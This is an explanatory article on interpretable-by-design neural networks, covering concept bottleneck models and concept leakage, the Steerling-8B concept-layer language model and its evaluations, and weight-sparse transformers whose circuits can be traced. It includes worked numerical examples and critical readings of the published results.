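A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts from the input, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) how to turn almost any neural network into one, though the idea is older. They give one layer exactly one unit per concept and train each unit to match its concept. If g predicts the concepts from an input x and f predicts the answer from them, the whole model is f(g(x)).

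Imagine a model that tells ducks from hawks using two concepts, webbed feet and a hooked beak. It calculates these scores:

duck = 3 × webbed − 2 × hooked

hawk = 3 × hooked − 2 × webbed

Given a photo of a hawk standing in weeds, the model wrongly detects webbed feet. A person can see the mistake and correct it:

| | Webbed feet | Hooked beak | Duck score | Hawk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own concepts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
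| After correction | 0 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The correction changes the answer from duck to hawk because the scores have no other source of information.

Koh and colleagues tested bottlenecks on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 data points from knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photos, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. They trained the two stages in three ways:

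- Independent. The second stage learns from the true concept labels, and receives the first stage's predictions only once training is over.
- Sequential. The first stage learns the concepts, and then the second stage learns from its predictions.
- Joint. Both stages learn together, and a setting λ determines how much accurate concepts matter relative to accurate answers.

They compared these with a standard network and a multitask network, which predicts the concepts alongside the answer but doesn't use those predictions to produce it. The X-ray column gives root-mean-square error on a four-level scale. Lower is better in both columns.

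| Model | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays. On birds, the joint version had an error rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network, and the other two versions were more than 6 points higher. The multitask network had the lowest error rate on birds, but it fails the nativeness condition because changing its prediction for wing colour does not change the predicted species.

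Koh and colleagues also tested a post-hoc approach by training linear probes to read the bird attributes from the standard network. The probes were wrong 9.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottlenecks. The standard network identified birds well without representing all these attributes in a form a linear probe could read accurately.

However, somebody has to choose the concepts and label the training examples, and shortcuts in labelling can undermine the concepts' meaning. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave every photo of a species the same attributes, by majority vote, so a crow photo is labelled as showing black wings even if the wings are out of view. A model can learn to predict these labels by recognizing the crow first and inferring the black wings from that, which reverses the intended order. This may help to explain why *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn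 as Intended?* (2021) found, using post-hoc methods, that a bottleneck's concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

### Concept leakage

Leakage happens when a concept's value carries information about something other than the named concept. Most bottlenecks pass on a graded value for each concept, such as a probability, instead of a yes or no, and small differences between those values can encode this extra information.

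*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a model must classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". The dataset contains no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer for both concepts is always no, and a second stage given only those answers could only guess. But graded concept values still help to predict whether the digit is odd or even. For instance, a model could give "this is a 4" a probability of 0.02 for every odd digit and 0.04 for every even one. Both values mean "almost certainly not a 4", but the second stage can use the difference between them to tell odd from even.

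Rounding each concept to yes or no removes this route. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports tests on artificial data in which the concepts contained no information about the answer. A bottleneck with graded concepts still had high accuracy, and rounding lowered it to about 50%, as it should with uninformative concepts. But rounding also discards uncertainty about a concept. The proposed remedy is to run the concept predictor several times with random parts switched off and to round each result before averaging. This kept accuracy near 50% on the uninformative concepts but raised it on tasks where uncertainty was useful.

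Rounding concepts to yes or no can't prevent all leakage. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and a jointly trained model could use unusual ones to encode extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that leakage may remain a problem whether concepts are graded or rounded. They also found that training concepts to be uncorrelated isn't enough to prevent it. One value can still encode several concepts, and two uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with x² is zero, even though x determines x².

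Independent training prevents the second stage from learning a hidden code, because the true concept labels it learns from don't contain one. In Koh and colleagues' bird task, the independently trained model misidentified 24.0% of birds, compared with 19.9% for the jointly trained model. Some of the joint model's advantage may come from leakage, though it could also come from the second stage learning to allow for mistakes in the predicted concepts.

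Another remedy is to add an unnamed channel for information that the named concepts leave out. Madsen and colleagues describe earlier image-generating models built this way. Training pushes the channel and the named concepts to carry different information, so the named concepts are less likely to encode things beyond their labels. This makes them easier to interpret, but they may explain little of the model's output if the unnamed channel ends up carrying most of the information.

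Stochastic bottlenecks address the related problem that concepts are often correlated. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that they represent the concepts with a joint probability distribution, so a person who corrects one concept can also shift the related ones. If a doctor marks a bone spur as present, for example, the model can raise its estimate for other signs of arthritis. The paper also covers ways to convert an ordinary trained model into a bottleneck model, so post-hoc and designed interpretability are not entirely separate.

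Leakage can also be a useful warning. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that if graded concepts predict the answer better than rounded ones, the list of concepts may be missing something relevant. Removing the leak without adding the missing concept would make the explanation more faithful but the model less accurate. Researchers still disagree about whether designers should always try to eliminate leakage, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) is a recent contribution to that debate.

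### Tracing, understanding the parts and understanding the whole

People who call a model interpretable may mean that its outputs can be traced to named parts, that people correctly understand those parts, or that people understand the entire computation. The model's structure can make its outputs traceable, as in a concept bottleneck, where researchers can calculate exactly how much each concept contributes. Researchers still need to test whether the names are accurate, using tests for leakage and checks with human readers. Understanding the entire computation also requires explaining how the model computes each concept.

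Rudin's rule list supports all three claims, although it doesn't explain why its patterns hold in the world. Koh and colleagues' bird model supports the first claim and only partly supports the second. It doesn't support the third, because an ordinary image network with millions of parameters still turns the photo into attributes. Madsen and colleagues likewise say that their definition guarantees answers to specified questions about a model but doesn't mean that people understand all of it.

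The same distinctions would apply to a model designed to abstain. A developer could add a concept named "the passage lacks the answer" and make the model decline whenever the concept's value is high. Anyone could then trace each abstention to that concept. But if longer questions also raised its value, the name would be misleading, as the name of a direction found by a difference in means can be. Even an accurate name would not explain how the earlier layers compared the question with the passage.

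## How does a language model built around named concepts work?

Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters that computes the score of each possible output token as a sum of contributions from concepts. It applies Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck to generating text, and has 33,732 named concepts, compared with 112 in their bird model. Guide Labs announced the public release of the model's weights in February 2026 (*Steerling-8B*, 2026), and Madsen and colleagues describe its design and training in full. Users can trace any part of its output to the prompt tokens that influenced it, the concepts that contributed to its scores, and similar passages in the training text.

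### Labelling the training text

A concept bottleneck needs labelled examples, and nobody can label a trillion tokens by hand. Guide Labs therefore built Atlas, a system that uses language models to draw up a list of concepts and label the training text with them. It works in five steps:

1. Split the text. The researchers took 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 to 256 tokens.
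2. Tag the chunks. Mistral Small, an openly available model with 24 billion parameters, wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. For a passage about finding rare Pokémon, the tags included "gaming", "shiny-mechanics" and "informational-guide". This produced about 14 million different tags.
3. Group the tags. An algorithm sorted them into 80,000 clusters by similarity of meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. Mistral scored how coherent each cluster was, and the researchers discarded about 17,000.
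4. Name the concepts. Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts.
5. Label everything. The researchers trained a small model on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks to predict which concepts a chunk contains, then ran it on the whole training text, about 11 billion chunks.

They also defined about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for categories relevant to AI alignment, which brings the total to 33,732. The list reflects the training text, and 38% of the concepts belong to science and mathematics.

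Earlier lists of concepts were much narrower. Madsen and colleagues give the example of *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, in which Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to define concepts for three text-classification datasets. The concepts for news articles were categories such as world, sport, business and technology. People can easily check such a list, but it covers little of what a general-purpose model writes about.

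The labels that Steerling learned from are fairly noisy. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means moderately present, Mistral rated how well tags and concepts fitted their chunks. The original tags averaged 3.62, but the labels predicted in the last step averaged 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count any rating of 2 or more as a success, although 2 means the connection is weak or tangential. Mistral was also rating tags and names it had written itself, but people rated small samples of the tags and concepts about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did.

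### Filling in masked tokens

Steerling is a masked diffusion model, which fills in gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right, one token at a time, as most language models do. During training, a special mask token replaces some of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts the originals from the rest. To write, the model starts with a block of 64 masks. At each step it fills in the position where it is most confident, and when the block is complete it moves on to the next one. Each position can attend only to its own block and earlier blocks.

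Guide Labs chose this design mainly to measure how much each prompt token matters. This requires comparing the output with and without the token, but an ordinary model isn't trained to handle missing tokens. Steerling is trained on masked text throughout, so replacing a token with a mask meets the validity condition in Madsen and colleagues' definition of interpretability. Guide Labs also expects that predicting several tokens jointly will suit concepts that span a phrase.

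In practice they don't simply swap in a mask. They use a method called integrated gradients, which moves a token's vector from the mask's vector T(mask) to its own vector T in S small steps and averages the gradient of the output score along the way:

influence = (1/S) × Σ (T − T(mask)) · gradient at each step

An ordinary gradient is zero wherever the score has levelled off, and averaging avoids this problem. If a score rises one-for-one with a feature's strength up to 1 and then stays flat, and the strength is 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and 0 for the rest. Its average is therefore 1/3, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives the true effect, 1.

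The two ends of this path are states that occurred in training, but the points in between are blends of a mask and a real token, which did not. This contradicts Madsen and colleagues' argument that the path stays within states from training. The attributions to prompt tokens are therefore less reliable than the comparison with a mask suggests.

The concept layer itself does not need masks. Guide Labs also added it to left-to-right models, which it used in the scaling experiments below.

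### Splitting the last hidden state

After the last of Steerling's 32 transformer layers, the model has a vector h of 4,096 numbers at each position. An ordinary model would calculate the score of each possible token y directly, as the dot product of h with a vector W(y) for that token. Steerling first splits h into three parts. Two small networks, f and g, read h and produce a value between 0 and 1 for every concept:

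k = σ(f(h)) for the known concepts, u = σ(g(h)) for the unknown ones

Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The known concepts are the 33,732 from Atlas. The 101,196 unknown concepts have no labels, and the model learns them during training. Every concept also has its own learned vector, Kᵢ for a known concept and Uⱼ for an unknown one. Multiplying each vector by its concept's value and adding up gives the first two parts, and the residual ε is whatever remains:

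k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ  û = Σ uⱼUⱼ  ε = h − k̂ − û

The score of token y is then

score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W(y)) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W(y)) + ε · W(y)

To keep explanations short, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones at each position.

Suppose the model is considering the word "verdict" and only two known concepts are active. The numbers are invented:

| Part | Value | Effect on "verdict" at full strength | Contribution |
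|---|---|---|---|
| Courtroom procedure (known) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Baking (known) | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All unknown concepts | | | 0.5 |
| Residual | | | 0.1 |
| Total score | | | 2.2 |

Setting "courtroom procedure" to zero and holding everything else fixed lowers the score to 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4. This effect follows from the sum, so calculating it doesn't require running the model.

A large contribution does not always affect which word the model chooses, because the choice depends on the differences between scores. If "courtroom procedure" also adds 1.8 to the score of "sentence", it does not raise the score of "verdict" relative to "sentence". Explaining why the model chose one word over another therefore requires comparing the contributions to both.

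### Why an exact sum may explain little

This decomposition is exact, as Madsen and colleagues emphasize, but it would be exact whatever the concepts were, because the residual makes up any difference. Adding the three parts gives k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û), which is h, so when nobody intervenes, the output is the same as if the model had used h directly. If random vectors replaced all the concept vectors, the contributions would still add up to h, although they would explain nothing.

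The prediction about removing a concept is also accurate only if the residual stays fixed. If the model recalculated the residual after the removal, the residual would rise from 0.1 to 1.9 and the score would return to 2.2. The arithmetic therefore can't show that the concepts carry the information the model needs.

Training gives a better reason to think they do. It randomly drops part of the residual, at a rate of 10% in the main training run and 30% later, so the model can't depend on it completely. Guide Labs also removed the residual from the trained model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. If most of the useful information had been in the residual, performance should have fallen sharply.

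Training without the residual from the start lowers accuracy more. In a test with a much smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, levelled off at about 31% without a residual and 36% with one. Guessing scores 25%, so the model without a residual improved on guessing by only about half as much. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design that had no residual, and reports accuracy almost equal to that of ordinary models. The later test suggests that forcing everything through the concepts lowers accuracy by more than that paper reported.

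### What training rewards

Four losses, all with equal weight, shape the concept layer:

- The language-modelling loss rewards the model for predicting the masked tokens.
- The concept loss rewards it for detecting the right known concepts.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to capture what the known ones leave out. It is the average of ‖û − (h − k̂*)‖², where k̂* is the known part calculated from the correct labels.
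- The independence loss penalizes covariance between k̂ and û, so that the unknown concepts don't repeat what the known ones already represent.

The concept loss has to deal with labels that apply to a whole chunk and don't specify which token expresses the concept. It combines the values at the chunk's masked tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

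If the values at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss compares P with the label. A high value at a single token is enough to match the label, so the model can place the concept anywhere in the chunk.

The Atlas labels record only the concepts found in a chunk, so a chunk may contain concepts that its labels leave out. The concept loss treats any unlabelled concept as absent. Where the labelling model missed a concept, Steerling therefore learned to miss it too.

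Another risk is concept leakage, where a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't cover. To limit it, Madsen and colleagues initially fed the correct labels to the output layer in place of the model's own concept values, much as in Koh and colleagues' independent training. They reduced this to half the time during the main run, and then to zero during a shorter second stage called mid-training, because no labels are available when people use the model. From then on, the language-modelling loss could push extra information into the concept values. In a small test, ending the substitution too early cut a score for how well concepts matched their names from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5. Madsen and colleagues do not report a direct test for leakage in the finished model, such as rounding the concept values to 0 or 1.

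### How much of the output the concepts cover

Since exactness is guaranteed, the value of the explanations depends on how much the concepts contribute and whether their names are accurate. Madsen and colleagues measured both at three stages of training:

| Measure | After main training | After mid-training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scores from concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
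| Match between names and promoted words (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap of known and unknown concepts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

The share in the first row is the sum of the sizes of the known and unknown parts, divided by the sum of the sizes of all three parts. In the "verdict" example it would be (1.6 + 0.5) / 2.2, or about 95%.

This measure combines named and unnamed concepts. Two models could both have a share of 89% even if named concepts supplied 80% of the scores in one and 10% in the other, though the first would be far easier to understand. Some evidence suggests that the unnamed concepts matter a great deal. When the researchers compressed the vectors for unnamed concepts in a small model to save memory and changed nothing else, the share fell from about 90% to 80%.

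The unknown concepts also need names before people can use them in an explanation. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them by listing the tokens whose scores each concept raises most. Some concepts were very clear. One promotes British spellings, another the word for "you" in six languages, and a third broken characters. Unknown concepts mostly scored 0.20 to 0.30 on a measure of coherence calculated from the model's own vectors, and known ones 0.35 to 0.45. Naming a concept after training by inspecting what it does is post-hoc interpretability, so only some of the concepts in Steerling's explanations have names by design.

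### Do the names fit?

Because Mistral named the concepts, the names might sound sensible without describing anything that people would recognize. Madsen and colleagues tested this with human volunteers. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words most typical of the chunks carrying its label, ranked by

lift = how common the word is in those chunks ÷ how common it is overall

A word that makes up 2% of the words in those chunks but 0.1% of all words has a lift of 20.

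In the first phase, nine people saw only these lists. They wrote a name for each concept and rated whether the words formed a recognizable idea. They found a recognizable idea in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and an incoherent list in 17%. In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from:

| Name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
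|---|---|
| Atlas's name | 3.98 |
| A name written by another person | 3.50 |
| Name of a concept with a similar meaning | 2.72 |
| Name of a neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

People therefore preferred Mistral's names to each other's. They also gave the wrong names low scores, so they weren't just approving anything plausible. But the 34 concepts tested are about 0.1% of the library, and the people who read the lists could make no sense of roughly one in six.

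The study also tested the concept library, not the model. It compared concept names with the words in labelled text, but Steerling might have learned something different from those labels. The 1-to-5 name-matching scores in the earlier table come closer to testing the model. For these, Mistral rated how well each concept's name fits the tokens its vector promotes most. A score of 3.81 means they mostly fit, with some noise. The scores measure what a concept does when active, but not whether it activates in the right places.

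Guide Labs reports that Steerling detected known concepts in new text with an AUROC of 0.962. If the figure describes how concepts rank within a passage, an average of 3.8% of the absent concepts score higher than a concept that is present. Steerling has so many concepts that this is about 1,300 of them. The published concept loss of 0.002 is also weak evidence of accurate detection. Chunks have about eight labels on average, and a model that gave every concept the same average chance of appearing would score about 0.0023.

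### Does the concept layer make a model worse?

To estimate the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right and diffusion models of many sizes, with and without the concept layer. They set four compute budgets for each type, trained several model sizes at each budget and found the size with the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to some exponent. These are the exponents and what they imply:

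| Model | Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 13% |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | 15% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11% |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15% |

As models grow, loss falls at least as fast with the concept layer as without it. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability worsens performance by a small, fixed amount at every scale. The results do suggest that the gap isn't growing, but the faster fall in loss is partly an artefact. The concept list has the same length in every model, so in the smallest one the concept layer holds 89% of all parameters. This makes the small models unusually weak for their size and exaggerates the improvement as they grow.

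The experiments also cover a narrower range than "three orders of magnitude" suggests. Training compute varies by a factor of about 31 among the models with concepts and about 17 among the ordinary models. The range exceeds three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling, which used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, which is reasonably close to the actual 2.72 given how far the curve was extrapolated. But nobody trained a version of Steerling without the concept layer, so the layer's effect on loss at full size is unknown.

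The interpretability measures also improved with compute. The concepts covered more of the output, and their vectors matched their names better. Forecasts for Steerling were less consistent on these measures. Its overlap between known and unknown concepts was 1.55, where lower is better. A forecast from compute alone was 2.16, and a second forecast, which used model size and amount of text separately and fitted the small models more closely, was 0.62. During Steerling's training, the match between names and promoted words peaked near 4 in the first third and then declined slightly.

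The concept layer holds about 4% of Steerling's parameters. That share would fall below 1% in the largest models if the list of concepts stayed the same, but Madsen and colleagues hope to expand the list to millions. Each known concept needs two sets of 4,096 numbers, one to detect it and one for its vector, so a million known concepts would take about 8 billion parameters, as many as all of Steerling. To expand the list that far, they would have to compress the known concepts as they did the unknown ones.

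On standard benchmarks, Steerling does moderately well against openly available models of similar size from 2023 to early 2025. The table gives average scores on seven tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
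| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

Steerling's base version scores 6 points below the average of the other six models, and its instruction-trained version scores 12 points below the average of the other five. The other models used between 2 and 16 times as much compute, which could account for much of the gap. Two training mistakes unrelated to concepts also lowered Steerling's scores. The share of masked tokens rose too high in the second half of the main run, and the training text contained too little mathematics and code. Mid-training on better data raised the score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 30% to 46%. These comparisons show that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but because the models differ in other ways, they can't show how much of the gap comes from the layer.

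### Steering with concepts that the model already has

In an ordinary model, researchers have to find a direction before they can steer with it. Steerling already has a vector for every concept. To make the model write about concept c, Madsen and colleagues scale its vector to length 1, giving e, and add a multiple of it at the masked positions in the later transformer layers:

h → h + γe, where γ = τ / (largest value of e · W(y) over all tokens y)

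The second formula adjusts for differences between concepts. If one direction raises its most favoured token's score by 0.5 per unit of strength and another by 2, a target τ of 4 gives strengths of 8 and 2.

This intervention is less predictable than removing a concept from the final sum because the added vector passes through the remaining transformer layers, which can amplify, change or ignore it. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts did not become active at any strength. The researchers attributed this to the absence of such additions in training. They therefore included short phases in mid-training in which they added concept vectors and rewarded the model for activating the concept and producing words typical of it.

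They tested steering on 72 random concepts. Mistral scored each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well it read, and the harmonic mean combines the two averages:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after main training | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after main training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
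| Steering, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but worse writing. Overall, the improved steering only matched a plain prompt given to the earlier, weaker model. Prompting the later model might have done better still, but Madsen and colleagues did not publish a result for it.

The harmonic mean of two averages can also overstate performance. If half the texts scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half the reverse, both averages would be 1 and so would their harmonic mean, even though every text had failed. When the harmonic mean is calculated for each text and then averaged, the score after mid-training is 0.96 instead of 1.15.

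Nguyen (2026) ran an earlier test in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, using 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.02 to 0.78 and lowered the quality score from 1.63 to 1.37. Nguyen did not compare steering with prompting.

Subtracting a concept's contribution to suppress it lowers the scores of some tokens but raises those of others. For a concept about academic publishing, subtraction promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore subtract the contribution only where it is positive. This works better in practice, but it is not the same as removing the concept from the sum.

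### Steering towards declining

Steerling might have a concept for uncertainty or for declining to answer, perhaps among its labels for tone or alignment. Madsen and colleagues do not list these labels, and Guide Labs has not reported trying to steer the model towards abstention.

The closest experiment, in Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), concerns safety refusal. The company recorded which concepts are active in the reply "I cannot help with that" and imposed the same pattern when the model received a harmful prompt. Combined with suppressing concepts linked to harmful content, this reduced the share of prompts that led to a harmful reply from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs reports a bigger effect than from training a Llama model on 10,000 corrective examples, though the two methods started from different models.

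Guide Labs doesn't report a refusal rate for harmless prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method is selective. Copying the pattern of "The passage does not contain the answer" would need a gate, just as adding an abstention direction does.

### The transformer underneath

The concept layer explains the last step of the computation, from h to the output scores. It does not explain how 32 transformer layers produced h, or how the networks f and g derive concept values from it. Integrated gradients can show which words in the prompt influenced a concept, but not what the layers did with them.

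Tracing an output to the training text doesn't fill this gap. A separate network converts Steerling's internal vectors into those of another model, and a search finds the most similar of the 11 billion chunks. Guide Labs' account of the safety experiment describes the retrieved documents as having shaped the output, but Madsen and colleagues claim only that they are similar. Some matches aren't even similar, such as a post titled "Changing culture through language" that was retrieved for a passage proving that the square root of 2 is irrational.

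Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developer, Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in the approach. It offers a product called Clarity that runs on Steerling, and it is looking for business partners. In a post on the forum GreaterWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, an outside critic argues that training concept values to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do affect the final scores, since changing one concept's value while holding the rest fixed changes them. But the concern is fair for the layers below, which may determine the answer in ways that the concepts don't reflect.

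In an outside test on medical triage, Basu and colleagues examined whether changing Steerling's concepts corrects the model's mistakes. Switching off its hazard concepts was no more useful than switching off random ones. Switching off a hazard concept is an odd way to make a model notice hazards, but if the named concepts had controlled this behaviour, the hazard concepts should have had a clearly different effect from random ones.

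## Can a model be trained so that its circuits are readable?

Steerling's concept layer leaves the 32 transformer layers beneath it unexplained. Some researchers are trying to make transformer layers themselves readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models trained at OpenAI with nearly all of their weights set to zero. A weight is a number that determines how strongly one part of a model affects another, so a weight of zero means no connection. With so few connections, a person can sometimes trace the entire circuit for a simple behaviour, which is a small set of connected parts that is enough to carry it out.

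### Superposition

Single neurons in ordinary models often respond to many unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them share. Suppose that a model has to store three concepts in two numbers. It could give them these directions:

- cats: (1, 0)
- taxes: (−0.5, 0.87)
- rain: (−0.5, −0.87)

If a text is only about taxes, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87). Its projection is 1 onto "taxes" and −0.5 onto each of the others, so a model that ignores negative values recovers the right concept. If all three concepts are present, their directions add up to zero and the information is lost. Superposition works because most concepts are absent most of the time. But someone who looks only at the activation's first number will see it change for all three concepts.

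In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. Most of the neurons had one recognizable function, such as responding to loud noises. To produce superposition deliberately, they then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the dense layer mixed together about 150 of the original neurons. This shows that compression can cause such mixing, but a model trained normally from the start might arrange its concepts differently.

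Ordinary neurons may also be less tangled than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do.

Forcing most weights to zero should discourage superposition, because a neuron needs up to 500 nonzero weights to read a concept spread over 500 numbers. If it can have only a few, the model does better to put the concept in one place. Limiting how many neurons are active, as Korznikov and colleagues did, doesn't limit how they are connected. In a post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the OpenAI researchers writes that zero weights are a very straightforward way to be sure that the parts of a model interact sparsely. The researcher considers the need to train a special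 model a downside, but accepts it because the circuits come out so clean.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on Python code that other language models had written. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring signs, and set the rest to zero. If a row is (0.9, −0.05, 0.3, −1.2) and half the weights are kept, it becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −1.2). A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it one of the largest.

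Training starts with all the weights and gradually reduces how many can be nonzero, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Training also limits activations, though only mildly, to 1 in 4 nonzero. A table of which token tends to follow which stays dense. It is easy to understand as it is, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

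To measure how readable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 tasks. Each gives the start of some Python code and two possible next tokens. For example, the model has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, or decide whether a variable holds a set or a string. They then searched for the smallest circuit that can do each task:

1. Treat every neuron, every attention channel, and every point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream as a node. Every nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge.
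2. Give each node an on/off switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training text, so it no longer responds to the input. Researchers call this mean ablation.
3. Adjust the switches to lower the sum of the model's loss on the task and a penalty for each node left on.
4. Keep the smallest set of nodes with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

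The same nodes have to work for every prompt in the task, whereas each circuit traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku explains only one prompt.

### Closing a string with the right quotation mark

The clearest result is a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges that closes strings almost perfectly. It uses one attention head. At each position, a head forms a query and compares it with a key from every earlier position. It then copies a weighted average of the values at those positions, with more weight where the query and key match. For code such as `print("hello`, the circuit works as follows:

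1. In an early layer, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is nearly constant, so the head attends to whichever earlier position has a large key. That is the opening quotation mark.
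4. The head copies the value from there. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

Gao and colleagues checked the simplification in step 3 on ordinary training text. Replacing the query with a true constant raised the model's loss about a sixth as much as removing it did, so the description is close but not exact.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges, of which this circuit uses 9. The other 32 link them to parts of the model that play no role in this task. Only some of the nodes had the same meaning across all the training text. The circuit fully explains how the model closes strings in these prompts, but it doesn't explain everything its parts do.

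### Predicting failures from a circuit

Another task is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it sits inside another list. The model has a detector for opening brackets, and an attention head averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far. A second head checks whether this average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose that the threshold is 0.15:

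| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with three stray brackets | 4 | 16 | 0.25 | Two (wrong) |

The numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then found them in the complete model. This is stronger evidence than the circuit's size, because the predictions were tested on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit and on a model with nothing switched off.

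Long lists also caused errors in ordinary dense models of similar ability. Those models may count brackets by averaging too, but long inputs could also cause errors with other counting methods.

The explanation is less complete than the one for quotation marks. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and it leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons, with 1,217 more edges, that Gao and colleagues judged redundant or unimportant. They had to rescale two of the remaining nodes to make up for some of what they removed.

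### How much smaller are the circuits?

Circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller across the tasks than those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training text. The main measure of size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models somewhat. If ten neurons each read from the same ten channels, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model with the same nodes might have 15. So part of the difference could appear even if both models needed the same number of nodes.

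Each circuit is sufficient for its task, because the model can still do the task when all other nodes are frozen at their average values. It is also necessary, because freezing only the circuit's nodes severely harms performance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is a lenient test. Their early circuits did much worse on a stricter test, which replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other random inputs.

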